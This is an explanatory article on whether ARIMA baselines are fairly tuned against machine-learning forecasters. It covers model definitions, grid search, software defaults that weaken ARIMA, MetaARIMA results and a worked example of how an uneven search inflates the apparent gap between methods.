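# Are ARIMA baselines fairly tuned when they are compared with machine-learning forecasters?

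## What are ARIMA, support vector regression and Bayesian networks, and what does tuning them mean?

Time series forecasting means predicting later values of a quantity from earlier ones, such as next month's cases of a disease from the monthly counts so far. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a family of linear models for this task that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularized in the 1970s. Researchers who propose a machine-learning forecaster often use ARIMA as the baseline, the simpler method they compare the new one with. Both methods have settings that researchers must choose before fitting the models. If they choose carefully for one method and hastily for the other, the results reflect that difference in care as well as the difference between the methods.

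Guo, Feng and colleagues (2020) provide a fairly ordinary example in *Prediction of hepatitis E using machine learning models*. They had 156 monthly incidence figures from the Chinese province of Shandong and held back the last 30 to compare forecasts. For ARIMA, they tested whether the series had a trend, then compared nine versions of the model and kept one, ARIMA(1,1,1). For support vector regression, a machine-learning method, they varied two settings, each from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁵. Whole steps of the exponent would give 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, but they probably tried more, since the settings they chose for a second series (22 and 0.01) are not whole powers of two. Support vector regression had a typical error of 0.0204 against 0.022 for ARIMA, about 7% lower. A neural network had a much lower error than either, 0.01, and they concluded that non-linear models outperform linear ones.

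With nine candidates against at least 256, we can't tell from the result how much of the 7%, if any, came from the searching. In other studies, the ARIMA search is closer to a manual one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Applications and Comparisons of Four Time Series Models in Epidemiological Surveillance Data*, fitted ARIMA to nine diseases using a short list of candidates for each, with two for typhoid fever and twelve for syphilis.

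### ARIMA

Suppose that a shop has these quarterly sales, in thousands:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Year 2 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Year 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 15 |

An ARIMA model has three whole-number orders, written (p, d, q). The middle one, d, concerns differencing, which replaces each value by its change from the value before, so that 10, 14, 18, 12 becomes 4, 4, −6. Differencing removes a trend, and d is the number of times to do it. With y′ for the series after differencing, the model is

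$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

where c is a constant and ε_t is the part of the value at time t that the earlier terms fail to predict. The φ terms are the autoregressive part, a weighted sum of the last p values. The θ terms are the moving-average part, a weighted sum of the last q forecast errors. If the model gave 12 for a quarter and sales came to 14, the error is 2, and with θ₁ = 0.5 the next forecast goes up by 1.

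Some familiar forecasters are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(1,0,0), or AR(1), uses only the previous value: y_t = c + φy_{t−1} + ε_t. The shop's second year ends with a value of 14, so with c = 7.5 and φ = 0.5 the next forecast is 7.5 + 0.5 × 14 = 14.5. The one after that is 14.75, and later forecasts approach a long-run level of 15. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the random walk, y_t = y_{t−1} + ε_t, in which the best forecast of the next value is the current one. The lecture slides *Chapter 9 ARIMA* identify it as the model behind the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation.

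None of this reaches back a whole year unless p or q is large. Seasonal ARIMA therefore adds a second set of orders, (P, D, Q), that work at steps of the seasonal period m, which is 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data. Setting D = 1 subtracts from each value the one from the same season a year earlier, which turns the shop's second year into 1, 2, 1, 2. P and Q count the past values and past errors at those yearly steps. The two sets of terms multiply, so ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,0,0)₄ written out in full is

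$$y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \Phi y_{t-4} - \phi\Phi y_{t-5} + \varepsilon_t$$

and two coefficients cover last quarter, the same quarter last year and the quarter before that. An ordinary autoregressive part would need twelve coefficients to reach back a year in monthly data. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season last year, is also in the family, as ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)ₘ.

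The hepatitis model, ARIMA(1,1,1), predicts this month's change in incidence from last month's change and last month's error. Neither it nor the eight alternatives had a seasonal term. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) ranked 400 seasonal configurations by forecast error on about 50,000 monthly series. ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,0,0), which is the hepatitis model plus one seasonal term, had the best average rank. Trying that term on the hepatitis series would have taken little effort, though it is unknown whether it would have helped.

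### Support vector regression

Support vector regression fits a function from inputs to an output and has no built-in way to represent time, so the forecaster first has to divide the series into examples. With three lags, or three past values as input, the shop's first two years give five examples, starting with (10, 14, 18) paired with 12 and (14, 18, 12) paired with 11. The number of lags, or lookback window, is also a setting. Guo and colleagues used three, so their support vector regression didn't have the figure from a year earlier as an input either.

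Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, describe the aim as a function that is as flat as possible while staying within a distance ε of the training values. In the linear case the function is f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and flat means small weights. Since no flat function usually stays within ε of every point, the method allows larger misses at a price and minimises

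$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ |y_i - f(x_i)| - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

The second term is the epsilon-insensitive loss. With ε = 1 and a true value of 12, an output of 12.5 has a loss of 0 and an output of 15 has a loss of 2. The penalty C sets the weight of this loss relative to the first term. A large C makes the function follow the training data closely, including its noise, and a very small C leaves the function nearly flat regardless of the data. Examples strictly inside the ε band have no effect on the fitted function. Examples on the edge of the band or outside it can affect the function, and those that do are called "support vectors".

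Support vector regression fits curved functions by replacing the inputs with their similarity to the training examples. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The forecast is then a weighted sum of the similarities between the latest lags and past stretches of the series. Smola and Schölkopf write the kernel with a width σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²), so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

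The choice of γ greatly changes how similar two stretches of the shop's figures appear. The stretches (10, 14, 18) and (11, 16, 19), a year apart, have a squared distance of 6. At γ = 0.125, their similarity is 0.47. At the bottom of the hepatitis range, γ = 2⁻¹⁰, it is 0.99, and nearly all stretches look alike. At the top, γ = 2⁵, it is effectively zero, and no past example affects the prediction for a new one. These numbers depend on the units of the data, which is one reason practitioners rescale a series first (Guo and colleagues rescaled theirs to between 0 and 1). Default settings can therefore be badly wrong for a given series, and support vector regression without any search would be a weak competitor to ARIMA.

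### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from some to others and no loops, plus a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a small example from *Predicting COVID-19 community infection relative risk with a Dynamic Bayesian Network*, heat-related illness depends on temperature and humidity, and humidity depends on temperature. The probability of any combination of values is the product of the pieces:

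$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\bigl(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i\bigr)$$

For forecasting, the arrows also have to run through time. A dynamic Bayesian network does this by repeating the diagram at every time step. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the usual form, which specifies the arrows within and between two successive time steps and applies the same pattern along the whole series.

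The simplest such network for the shop has one variable, sales, with an arrow from each quarter to the next. Many Bayesian networks use categories, so this one labels sales of 15 or more "high" and the rest "low". In the first two years, two of the four quarters that followed a low quarter were high, as was one of the three that followed a high quarter. The conditional probability of a high quarter is therefore 1/2 after a low quarter and 1/3 after a high one. Year two ends with a low quarter, so the network gives the next quarter an even chance of being high.

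That forecast depends on the cut point. With the cut point at 13, the last quarter counts as high, and the probability of another high quarter is 3/4. *Assessment of the organizational factors in incident management practices in healthcare*, which concerns classification rather than forecasting, reports 78.7% accuracy for a network with two states per variable and 70.0% with three. Some of that difference may arise simply because it is easier to guess between two categories than three, which makes it hard to use accuracy to choose the number of states.

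The forecaster also chooses the network's structure. An arrow from the calendar quarter to sales would let the network represent the season, but its probability table would then have eight rows, and the shop has only seven observed transitions to fill them. Links further back in time cause the same problem. In *Multivariate Time Series Modelling and Forecasting with High Order Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Quesada (2023) forecast the temperature inside an industrial furnace and found that linking more past steps helped up to a point. With so few observations, the prior, which is the distribution the forecaster assumes before looking at the data, has a real effect on the estimates. Adding one imaginary observation to each cell, a common choice, changes the 1/3 above to 2/5.

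Some Bayesian networks use continuous variables instead of categories. If each variable is a linear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, a network that links one variable to its last p values is an autoregressive model, or ARIMA(p,0,0). A method's name can therefore make it seem more different from its baseline than it is.

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network in which each connection weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Its nodes are computing units, whereas the nodes of a Bayesian network represent real-world variables. Comparison tables tend to abbreviate "Bayesian neural network" to BNN, which readers can easily take to mean a Bayesian network.

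### Parameters, hyperparameters and grid search

Fitting a model means estimating its parameters from the training data. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before fitting starts.

| Method | Parameters | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | constant, φ and θ coefficients | orders (p, d, q) and (P, D, Q) |
| Support vector regression | weights on the training examples, constant b | C, ε, γ, number of lags |
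| Bayesian network | conditional probabilities | structure, cut points, prior |

Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters. The search space is the set of configurations the search may try, and the tuning budget is the number it does try or the computing time it takes. The simplest method is grid search, which *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) defines as trying every combination of listed values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. For support vector regression, *Solar Power Forecasting Using Support Vector Regression* (2017) gives the usual grid, in which C runs from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵ and γ from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³, with each value four times the last. That makes 110 pairs, and testing each pair with four values of ε and five lag lengths would make 2,200 combinations. Random search, the main simple alternative, draws combinations at random and works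 better when only some of the settings matter.

*Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines* (2022) describes grid search for both ARIMA-type models and support vector regression. The criterion used to choose the best settings often differs between the two, though. Guo and colleagues chose the ARIMA orders by BIC, which rewards fit to the training data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. They chose C and γ for support vector regression by error under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Software such as AutoARIMA automates the choice of ARIMA orders, usually with a similar criterion to BIC called AICc.

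The number of configurations tried gives some idea of the tuning budget, but it is weak evidence that the search included what the series needed. *Optimizing support vector machines and autoregressive integrated moving average methods*, a study of gaps in heart-rate recordings, tried 75 ARIMA orders at seven lengths of training data, 525 combinations in all. But p and q both started at 1, so the grid left out AR(1) and the random walk. The rainfall comparison in *Quantum machine learning geospatial time-series by seasonal encoding* (2026) tried 182 ARIMA candidates on monthly data, with p as high as 12 but no seasonal terms. It selected ARIMA(7,0,6), which has thirteen coefficients but no direct link to the same month of the previous year.

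### Measuring the forecasts

A search chooses the candidate that scores best on a validation set. The best of many scores is partly luck, so a fair comparison measures the chosen model on a separate test set. In forecasting, the training, validation and test sets have to follow one another in time. The rainfall study did this in the standard way. It fitted each ARIMA candidate to the first 364 months, compared the candidates on the next 70, refitted the chosen one to all 434, and tested it on the last 105. For the shop, the same scheme might use the first six quarters for training, the next two for validation and the third year for testing.

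The test forecasts can all start from one date, or the starting date can move. In rolling-origin evaluation the forecaster predicts the first test value, then adds the true value to the record and predicts the next, as the rainfall study did month by month. From a single starting date, at the end of year two, the shop's two naive forecasts for year three look like this:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
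|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 13 | 17 | 22 | 15 | | |
| Naive | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 3.25 | 4.33 |
| Seasonal naive | 11 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

With a rolling origin and one-step forecasts, the naive method predicts 14, 13, 17 and 22. Its mean absolute error rises to 4.25 because, in a seasonal series, last quarter's value predicts this quarter's poorly. The seasonal naive forecast stays the same because it uses only values from a year earlier.

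RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses dominate it. The naive forecast misses by 8 in the third quarter, which contributes 64 of its total squared error of 75. Both RMSE and the mean absolute error are in the units of the series, so they can't be meaningfully averaged over a shop and a hospital. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, avoids this problem by dividing the mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. Over the shop's first two years, the one-step naive forecast is off by 4 on average, so the seasonal naive forecast, with a mean absolute error of 1.75, has a MASE of 1.75 / 4 = 0.44.

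For seasonal data, many authors divide by the training error of the seasonal naive forecast, as Cerqueira and colleagues do for monthly and quarterly series. For the shop that error is 1.5, so the seasonal naive forecast now has a MASE of 1.17. It scores above 1 only because year three was harder to predict than year two, so a MASE above 1 does not show that a method did worse than the naive forecast on the test data.

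### Local and global models

ARIMA is a local model, meaning that it is fitted separately to each series. The hepatitis support vector regression was local too. A global model is a single model fitted to many series at once, and forecasters now commonly use neural networks and tree-based methods this way. A pretrained forecaster is a large neural network trained in advance on a great many series and then applied to new ones. A local model can learn little about how retail sales vary over a year from eight quarters of one shop's sales, whereas a global model can use data from a thousand shops.

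One search can tune a global model for the whole collection, while local ARIMA needs a search for every series. Cerqueira and colleagues gave AutoARIMA a budget of 94 configurations per series, which would mean up to 94,000 small fits for a thousand series. Their own method is partly global and partly local. It suggests orders for a new series based on which orders did well across a collection of 95,000 series, then fits an ordinary local ARIMA model to the new series alone.

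## How is an ARIMA model tuned, and how much accuracy does a poor choice cost?

Forecasters first chose ARIMA orders by inspecting plots, and some still do. Others leave the choice to software. Either method can produce a good model or a poor one, and a results table may list both simply as "ARIMA".

### The Box-Jenkins procedure

The manual procedure comes from Box and Jenkins. As Cerqueira and colleagues summarize it, the forecaster goes through identification, estimation and diagnostic checking, and starts again if the checks fail. In identification, the forecaster first differences the series until it looks stationary, meaning that its average and its pattern of correlations no longer change over time. This sets d and D, and two plots then suggest the other orders.

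The first plot is the autocorrelation function, the correlation of the series with its own values one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. Over the shop's three years, it is 0.09 at a lag of one quarter, −0.50 at two quarters and 0.53 at four. The second plot is the partial autocorrelation function, the correlation at each lag after removing the effect of the shorter lags. The partial autocorrelations of a purely autoregressive series drop to about zero after lag p, and the ordinary autocorrelations of a purely moving-average series do so after lag q. When a series mixes the two, neither plot drops to about zero at a clear lag, and the forecaster has to try several combinations of p and q.

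Reading these plots takes a fair amount of data. With n observations, a correlation within about 2/√n of zero could easily be due to chance. For the shop's 12 quarters that limit is 0.58, so even the correlation at a lag of four quarters doesn't exceed it, although the yearly pattern is obvious from the sales figures.

In the estimation phase, the computer finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. The forecaster then examines the residuals, which are the model's one-step errors on the training data. They should look like white noise, with no correlation between them. If a monthly model has no seasonal term, its residuals will often be correlated at lag 12. The forecaster then adds a seasonal term, estimates the model again and rechecks the residuals.

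The Box-Jenkins procedure requires expertise, and nobody can inspect plots for thousands of series. Readers also can't easily tell how carefully it was applied, because a paper that reports following it may have relied on an experienced analyst who worked through several rounds or on someone who looked at one pair of plots.

### The Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, replaced the plots with statistical tests and a search, because businesses often need forecasts for many series. Their function, auto.arima, is part of the forecast package for the programming language R. The newer R package fable and the Python libraries pmdarima and statsforecast have their own versions. The current R code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, differs slightly from the 2008 description and works as follows.

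The function chooses the differencing first. It chooses D by splitting the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and takes a seasonal difference if the seasonal pattern is strong enough relative to the remainder. It chooses d with a unit-root test, which checks whether a series needs differencing. The default is the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the function differences the series and tests again, up to two differences.

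The function then fits four starting models. For seasonal data they are

- ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)
- ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)
- ARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0)
- ARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1)

Each starting model includes a constant if the series is differenced at most once in total, in which case the function also tries the second model without one. It keeps the model with the lowest AICc and varies it by raising or lowering P and Q by one, separately and then together, doing the same with p and q, and adding or removing the constant. As soon as a variation has a lower AICc, the function restarts from that model. If ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) is the best starting model for a monthly series, the first new variation is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,0), then ARIMA(0,1,1)(1,1,1), and so on. The search ends when no variation has a lower AICc, or after 94 models.

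With p and q up to 5 and P and Q up to 2, there are 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations for a given amount of differencing, and the stepwise search skips most of them. It can stop at a model that is better than its immediate neighbors but worse than one further away. According to Hyndman's documentation, the defaults are meant for working quickly on many series. For a single series, Hyndman recommends turning off both the stepwise search and the approximations described below. Many comparisons with machine learning involve only one series or a few, so the defaults search less than Hyndman advises for such cases.

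### AICc and held-out error

Adding a coefficient to a model almost always improves its fit to the training data, so a search needs some way to charge for it. IMSL's *Automatic ARIMA selection*, the documentation of a numerical software library, gives the two usual formulas as

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2r \qquad\qquad \text{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2r\,\frac{n}{n-r-1}$$

where L is the likelihood of the training data under the fitted model, n is the number of observations and r is the number of parameters. For a model without a constant or seasonal terms, r is p + q + 1, where the extra parameter is the size of the random noise. The two criteria are nearly the same for long series, but AICc charges much more when n is small.

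With 12 observations, going from three parameters to four raises the AICc penalty from 9.0 to 13.7. Since −2 ln L is roughly n times the logarithm of the error variance, the fourth parameter has to cut that variance by about a third to lower the AICc. With 120 observations, a cut of about 2% is enough. AICc therefore tends to select a very small model for a short series, which is often right, because a few years of data are too little to estimate many coefficients precisely.

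Researchers usually tune machine-learning forecasters by their error on held-out data instead. This measures forecast accuracy directly, at any horizon of interest, whereas the likelihood in AICc reflects errors one step ahead. Researchers can also use held-out error to compare models with different amounts of differencing. AICc can't compare these models fairly because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood, which is why the algorithm above uses a test to choose d.

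On the other hand, a validation set may consist of a single year. Twelve monthly errors are a noisy basis for choosing among dozens of models, and the candidates have to be fitted without those months. A rolling origin makes the held-out score less noisy but multiplies the number of fits. AICc uses the whole training series and needs one fit per candidate. Neither AICc nor held-out error is plainly unfair to ARIMA. Researchers who want to use the same criterion for ARIMA and the machine-learning models can choose held-out error, since pmdarima has an option for it, according to the documentation of aeon, a Python toolkit that includes a pmdarima wrapper.

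### Defaults that weaken the baseline

Much depends on how a researcher calls the software. These are the main settings in four packages when the user changes nothing:

| Package | Seasonal period | Largest p and q | Largest P and Q | Approximate fits during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forecast (R) | the one stored with the series | 5 | 2 | for over 150 observations or a period over 12 |
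| fable (R) | from the dates | 5 | 2 | for over 150 observations or a period over 12 |
| pmdarima (Python) | 1 | 5 | 2 | no |
| statsforecast (Python) | 1 | 5 | 2 | no |

The seasonal period is the default most likely to spoil a baseline. In both Python packages, aeon and statsforecast, it is 1, meaning no season. According to aeon's documentation, users need to set it to 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data. statsforecast also has a separate option for seasonal models, which is on by default in the function signature published by Nixtla, the company behind the package, but it has no effect while the period is 1. A researcher could pass in ten years of monthly data, see that seasonal models are on, and still get a model that cannot represent a season. In R, auto.arima reads the period from the series object, so it is correct for a properly labelled monthly series and 1 for a plain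 column of numbers.

R's auto.arima also restricts seasonal models for short series. It allows a P or Q above zero only if the data cover at least three full seasons, and it applies a seasonal difference automatically only if they cover more than two. Given the shop's first two years of data, it would therefore try only non-seasonal models, even though the seasonal naive forecast had about half the error of the naive one in year three. The user can still set D = 1 by hand.

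The caps on p and q matter less often. They rule out autoregressions with hundreds of lags, and the R function lowers them to 3 for quarterly data. A second cap limits the sum p + q + P + Q. It is 6 in fable and 5 in the forecast package, where it applies only if the user turns off the stepwise search. The limit of 5 leaves 96 of the 324 combinations, so a user who follows Hyndman's advice to turn off the stepwise search for a single series searches more thoroughly but over a smaller space, unless they also raise the limit.

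The limit can exclude a model that the stepwise search would choose. In an example in Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Model*, statsforecast selected ARIMA(4,0,3)(0,1,1) with a period of 12 for 536 months of candy production. The model's orders sum to 8, which neither of the R limits would allow. Excluding it might not hurt the forecasts, since a lower AICc doesn't guarantee a lower error on new data.

Approximation saves time on long series by ranking the candidate models with a quicker calculation based on squared errors. The software then fits the top-ranked model properly, so the final coefficients are sound, but the choice of orders may not be. By default, an older version of AutoGluon, a toolkit that automates machine learning, used the approximation with ARIMA and trained only on the last 2,500 values of each series. According to its documentation, shortening the series usually doesn't affect accuracy.

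The software version can also affect an ARIMA model's accuracy. Earlier releases of statsforecast left out the constant by default, and a copy of the release notes on ecosyste.ms lists its return as a change in version 2.0.0. Without a constant, an undifferenced model's forecasts move towards zero instead of the series average, and a model with one difference can't project a steady trend. A paper that used an old release with default settings may have tested a weaker ARIMA than the same code would produce today.

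The combined effect of these choices is hard to estimate in general, but Nixtla compared three automatic ARIMA functions on daily, hourly and weekly series from the M4 forecasting competition. On the daily series, MASE was 3.26 for statsforecast, 3.35 for pmdarima and 4.46 for R's auto.arima. The R function's error was 37% higher than statsforecast's, although all three implement essentially the same algorithm. On the weekly series the difference was 10%. Nixtla has an interest in the result and doesn't explain the difference. Still, the 37% gap is several times the 7% by which support vector regression beat ARIMA on the hepatitis series.

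Slow fitting partly explains why ARIMA baselines are poorly tuned, since a researcher with a deadline might well turn off the seasonal component. In the notebook where Nixtla prints the signature, pmdarima took 886 seconds on two hourly series with a daily season. At that rate, all 414 hourly series in the M4 data would take about 51 hours.

### What the choice of orders is worth

The MetaARIMA experiments give the best evidence of how much accuracy a poor choice loses, because Cerqueira and colleagues ran fixed and automatic ARIMA models on the same 5,141 series. The series came from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions and a third competition on tourism data, and the models forecast the last 12 months, 8 quarters or 6 years of each. Four of the baselines, AR(1), MA(1), ARIMA(1,0,1) and ARIMA(2,1,2), used the same orders for every series and had no seasonal term. The automatic model was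 AutoARIMA from statsforecast with its default search.

The table gives the average MASE. The "best fixed" column shows the result for whichever of the four fixed models did best on that collection's test data. This overstates the accuracy a forecaster could expect from a fixed model, since they wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

| Series | AR(1) | Best fixed | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | MetaARIMA | AutoTheta |
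|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 1.517 | 1.263 | 1.123 | 0.916 | 0.871 | 0.923 |
| M3 monthly | 1.187 | 0.979 | 1.002 | 0.737 | 0.714 | 0.724 |
| Tourism monthly | 4.223 | 2.909 | 1.344 | 1.217 | 1.166 | 1.435 |
| M1 quarterly | 2.101 | 1.958 | 2.078 | 1.688 | 1.703 | 1.667 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.690 | 1.393 | 1.425 | 1.233 | 1.140 | 1.119 |
| Tourism quarterly | 4.584 | 2.102 | 1.699 | 1.618 | 1.495 | 1.648 |
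| M1 yearly | 5.296 | 4.293 | 4.894 | 3.791 | 3.820 | 3.659 |
| M3 yearly | 3.378 | 3.166 | 3.172 | 3.131 | 3.090 | 2.610 |
| Tourism yearly | 4.132 | 3.642 | 3.792 | 3.635 | 3.477 | 3.448 |

Replacing a fixed non-seasonal ARIMA model with ordinary automatic selection reduces error far more than refining the automatic selection does. On the M3 monthly series, replacing AR(1) with AutoARIMA lowers the error by 38%, and replacing AutoARIMA with MetaARIMA lowers it by another 3%. On the Tourism monthly series, the reductions are 71% and 4%. Even compared with the best fixed model, automatic selection lowers the error by 25% to 58% on the monthly collections.

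A fixed model loses much less accuracy on yearly data. On the M3 and Tourism yearly series, AutoARIMA was only 1.1% and 0.2% better than the best fixed model, while MetaARIMA improved on AutoARIMA by 1.3% and 4.3%. Yearly series have no seasonality, so the fixed models' larger losses on monthly data probably come mostly from their missing seasonal terms. The Tourism monthly results support this, since repeating the value from the same month a year earlier gave less than half the error of the best fixed model. The experiments didn't include an AutoARIMA run without seasonal terms, which would have settled the question.

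AR(1) did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on all nine collections (on yearly data, that forecast repeats the last value). So if a machine-learning method has only been shown to beat AR(1), we don't know whether it would beat a forecast that involves no fitting.

No single set of ARIMA orders is safe to use for every series. When Cerqueira and colleagues ranked 400 configurations on monthly data, even those with the best average ranks were among the worst for some series. Configurations with more parameters did slightly better on average, but the best ones were not the largest.

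### What better selection adds

MetaARIMA chooses from 400 seasonal configurations, which cover every combination of p and q from 0 to 4 with d, P, D and Q each 0 or 1. For yearly data, it chooses from 50. Cerqueira and colleagues fitted all the configurations to the M4 series and recorded their errors on held-out data. They described each series with 42 numbers, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and trained a model to predict from these which configurations would be in the best 25%.

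For a new series, MetaARIMA uses the model's predictions to shortlist 25 configurations that are promising but not too similar. It fits all 25 to the most recent four seasons of data, discards the half with the worse AICc, doubles the length of data and repeats until one is left. It thus combines the two criteria, using held-out errors from other series to draw up the shortlist and AICc on the series itself to choose from it. One weakness is that the shortlist can mix models with different amounts of differencing, which AICc doesn't compare fairly.

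MetaARIMA had a lower error than AutoARIMA on seven of the nine collections. Its error was higher on the M1 quarterly and M1 yearly series, the two smallest collections, but by less than 1% on each. The largest gains were just under 8%, on the M3 and Tourism quarterly series. On all three yearly collections, MetaARIMA had a higher error than AutoTheta, by 16% on M3. AutoTheta is an automatic version of the Theta method, a relative of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from averages that give recent values more weight. Even a well-chosen ARIMA can therefore be a weaker baseline than another simple method. AutoARIMA had a worse average rank than both AutoTheta and automatic exponential smoothing.

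Uneven tuning may also explain part of these gains. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the model behind MetaARIMA with a 50-step random search on the M4 data but left AutoARIMA at its defaults. They also report that MetaARIMA processes 66% fewer observations than AutoARIMA on the M3 monthly series, based on 94 AutoARIMA configurations per series. But Nixtla's documentation gives 94 as the maximum for the stepwise search, which often stops sooner. Their total of 14,140,044 observations is exactly 94 times the size of the training data, so they seem to have assumed that every search reached the maximum. If AutoARIMA stopped after 32 models on average, MetaARIMA would no longer process fewer observations. The count also excludes the roughly 30 million ARIMA fits needed to build MetaARIMA.

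For the comparison with machine learning, the most telling results are those against three pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and TimesFM, which Cerqueira and colleagues applied to the monthly series without further training:

| Series | AutoARIMA | MetaARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.916 | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| M3 monthly | 0.737 | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
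| Tourism monthly | 1.217 | 1.166 | 1.166 | 1.250 | 1.359 |

Chronos-2's error is 4% to 6% lower than AutoARIMA's. Compared with MetaARIMA's, it is 3% lower on M3, less than 1% lower on M1 and no lower on Tourism. Choosing the orders better therefore closes about half of the gap on M3, nearly all of it on M1 and all of it on Tourism. MetaARIMA also beat TimesFM on all three collections and Moirai 2 on two. Unlike AutoARIMA, however, MetaARIMA was trained on the M4 series. If AR(1) had been the only ARIMA baseline, Chronos-2 would have appeared to cut the error by 42% on M3 and 72% on Tourism.

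A bigger search would not necessarily have produced a stronger ARIMA. When Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of MetaARIMA's shortlist, accuracy improved quickly from 5 candidates to about 20, was best at 30, and then gradually declined. They attribute the decline to overfitting the validation set, but this fits their method poorly because the final choice uses AICc on the training data, with no validation set. It seems more likely that a longer shortlist includes configurations that did poorly on similar series, and AICc sometimes picks one. Either way, a researcher who tried all 400 configurations to be fair might have got a worse baseline than one who tried 30 sensible ones.

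## How can grid search create or enlarge a gap between two forecasters?

A search over settings can lower a method's reported error by finding settings that really forecast better or settings that happen to suit the validation data. If researchers report the error on the same data they used to choose the settings, the result partly reflects luck. Both effects usually grow with the number of configurations tried, so a comparison tends to favor the method with the larger search even when the two methods are equally good.

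### A worked example

Suppose two methods have the same distribution of errors on new data across their configurations, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each configuration's validation error is its error on new data plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors on new data and the noise are independent and normally distributed. A researcher tries 320 configurations of one method and 10 of the other, and keeps the configuration of each method with the lowest validation error.

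The validation scores have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. On average, the lowest of 320 normal draws is 2.90 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10 is 1.54 below it. The best validation scores are therefore about 10 − 2.90 × 0.5 = 8.55 for the larger search and 10 − 1.54 × 0.5 = 9.23 for the smaller one. Real differences account for 0.4² / 0.5² = 64% of the variance in the scores, so on average only 64% of the improvement over the mean remains on new data. The expected errors on new data are 10 − 0.64 × 1.45 = 9.07 for the larger search and 10 − 0.64 × 0.77 = 9.51 for the smaller one.

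| Configurations tried | Winner's validation score | Winner's error on new data | Difference due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 9.23 | 9.51 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 8.92 | 9.31 | 0.39 |
| 320 | 8.55 | 9.07 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 8.38 | 8.96 | 0.58 |

On the validation scores, the method with 320 tries leads by 0.68. Scoring both methods on a separate test set removes the part of that lead due to luck, but a gap of 0.44, or 4.6%, remains because the larger search found a configuration with lower error on new data. It would be a mistake to credit the method for this gap, since the other one would have done just as well with the same search. If the researcher reports the validation score for the new method and the test error for the baseline, the gap grows to 0.96.

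The first few configurations tried reduce error the most. Going from one configuration to 10 lowers the error on new data by 0.49, a larger reduction than going from 10 to 320. A baseline with a single untuned configuration is therefore at a severe disadvantage, and even a modest search would remove about half of that disadvantage.

Real grids give smaller figures than these because neighboring grid points are correlated. In support vector regression, penalties of C = 8 and C = 16 often lead to nearly the same forecasts, so trying both adds little to trying one. If the 320 points were equivalent to only 40 independent ones, the advantage over 10 independent configurations would fall from 0.44 to 0.20. The example shows that two equally good methods can end up several percent apart, but its spreads are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the 7% gap in the hepatitis study came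 from the search.

### The range and spacing of the grid

Searching more configurations doesn't help if the grid leaves out the good ones. This may have happened in the rainfall study, where no ARIMA candidate had a seasonal term.

The spacing of the grid values can have the same effect. In the shop's data, the squared distance is 6 between (10, 14, 18) and (11, 16, 19), which come from the same season, and 68 between (10, 14, 18) and (14, 18, 12), which come from different seasons. With γ = 0.01, the similarities are 0.94 and 0.51, so support vector regression can learn from the same season last year and still tell the seasons apart. A grid of 0.001, 1 and 1,000 covers a wide range but has no value near 0.01. At 0.001 both similarities are above 0.93, and at 1 both are close to zero.

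Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that changing the grid can overturn a published conclusion. They compared three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training, on image classification. They first repeated an earlier experiment that tuned only the learning rate, or step size, and left the other settings of one optimizer, Adam, at their defaults. Adam did worse than the two simpler optimizers. When they also tuned a second Adam setting, ε, all three did about equally well.

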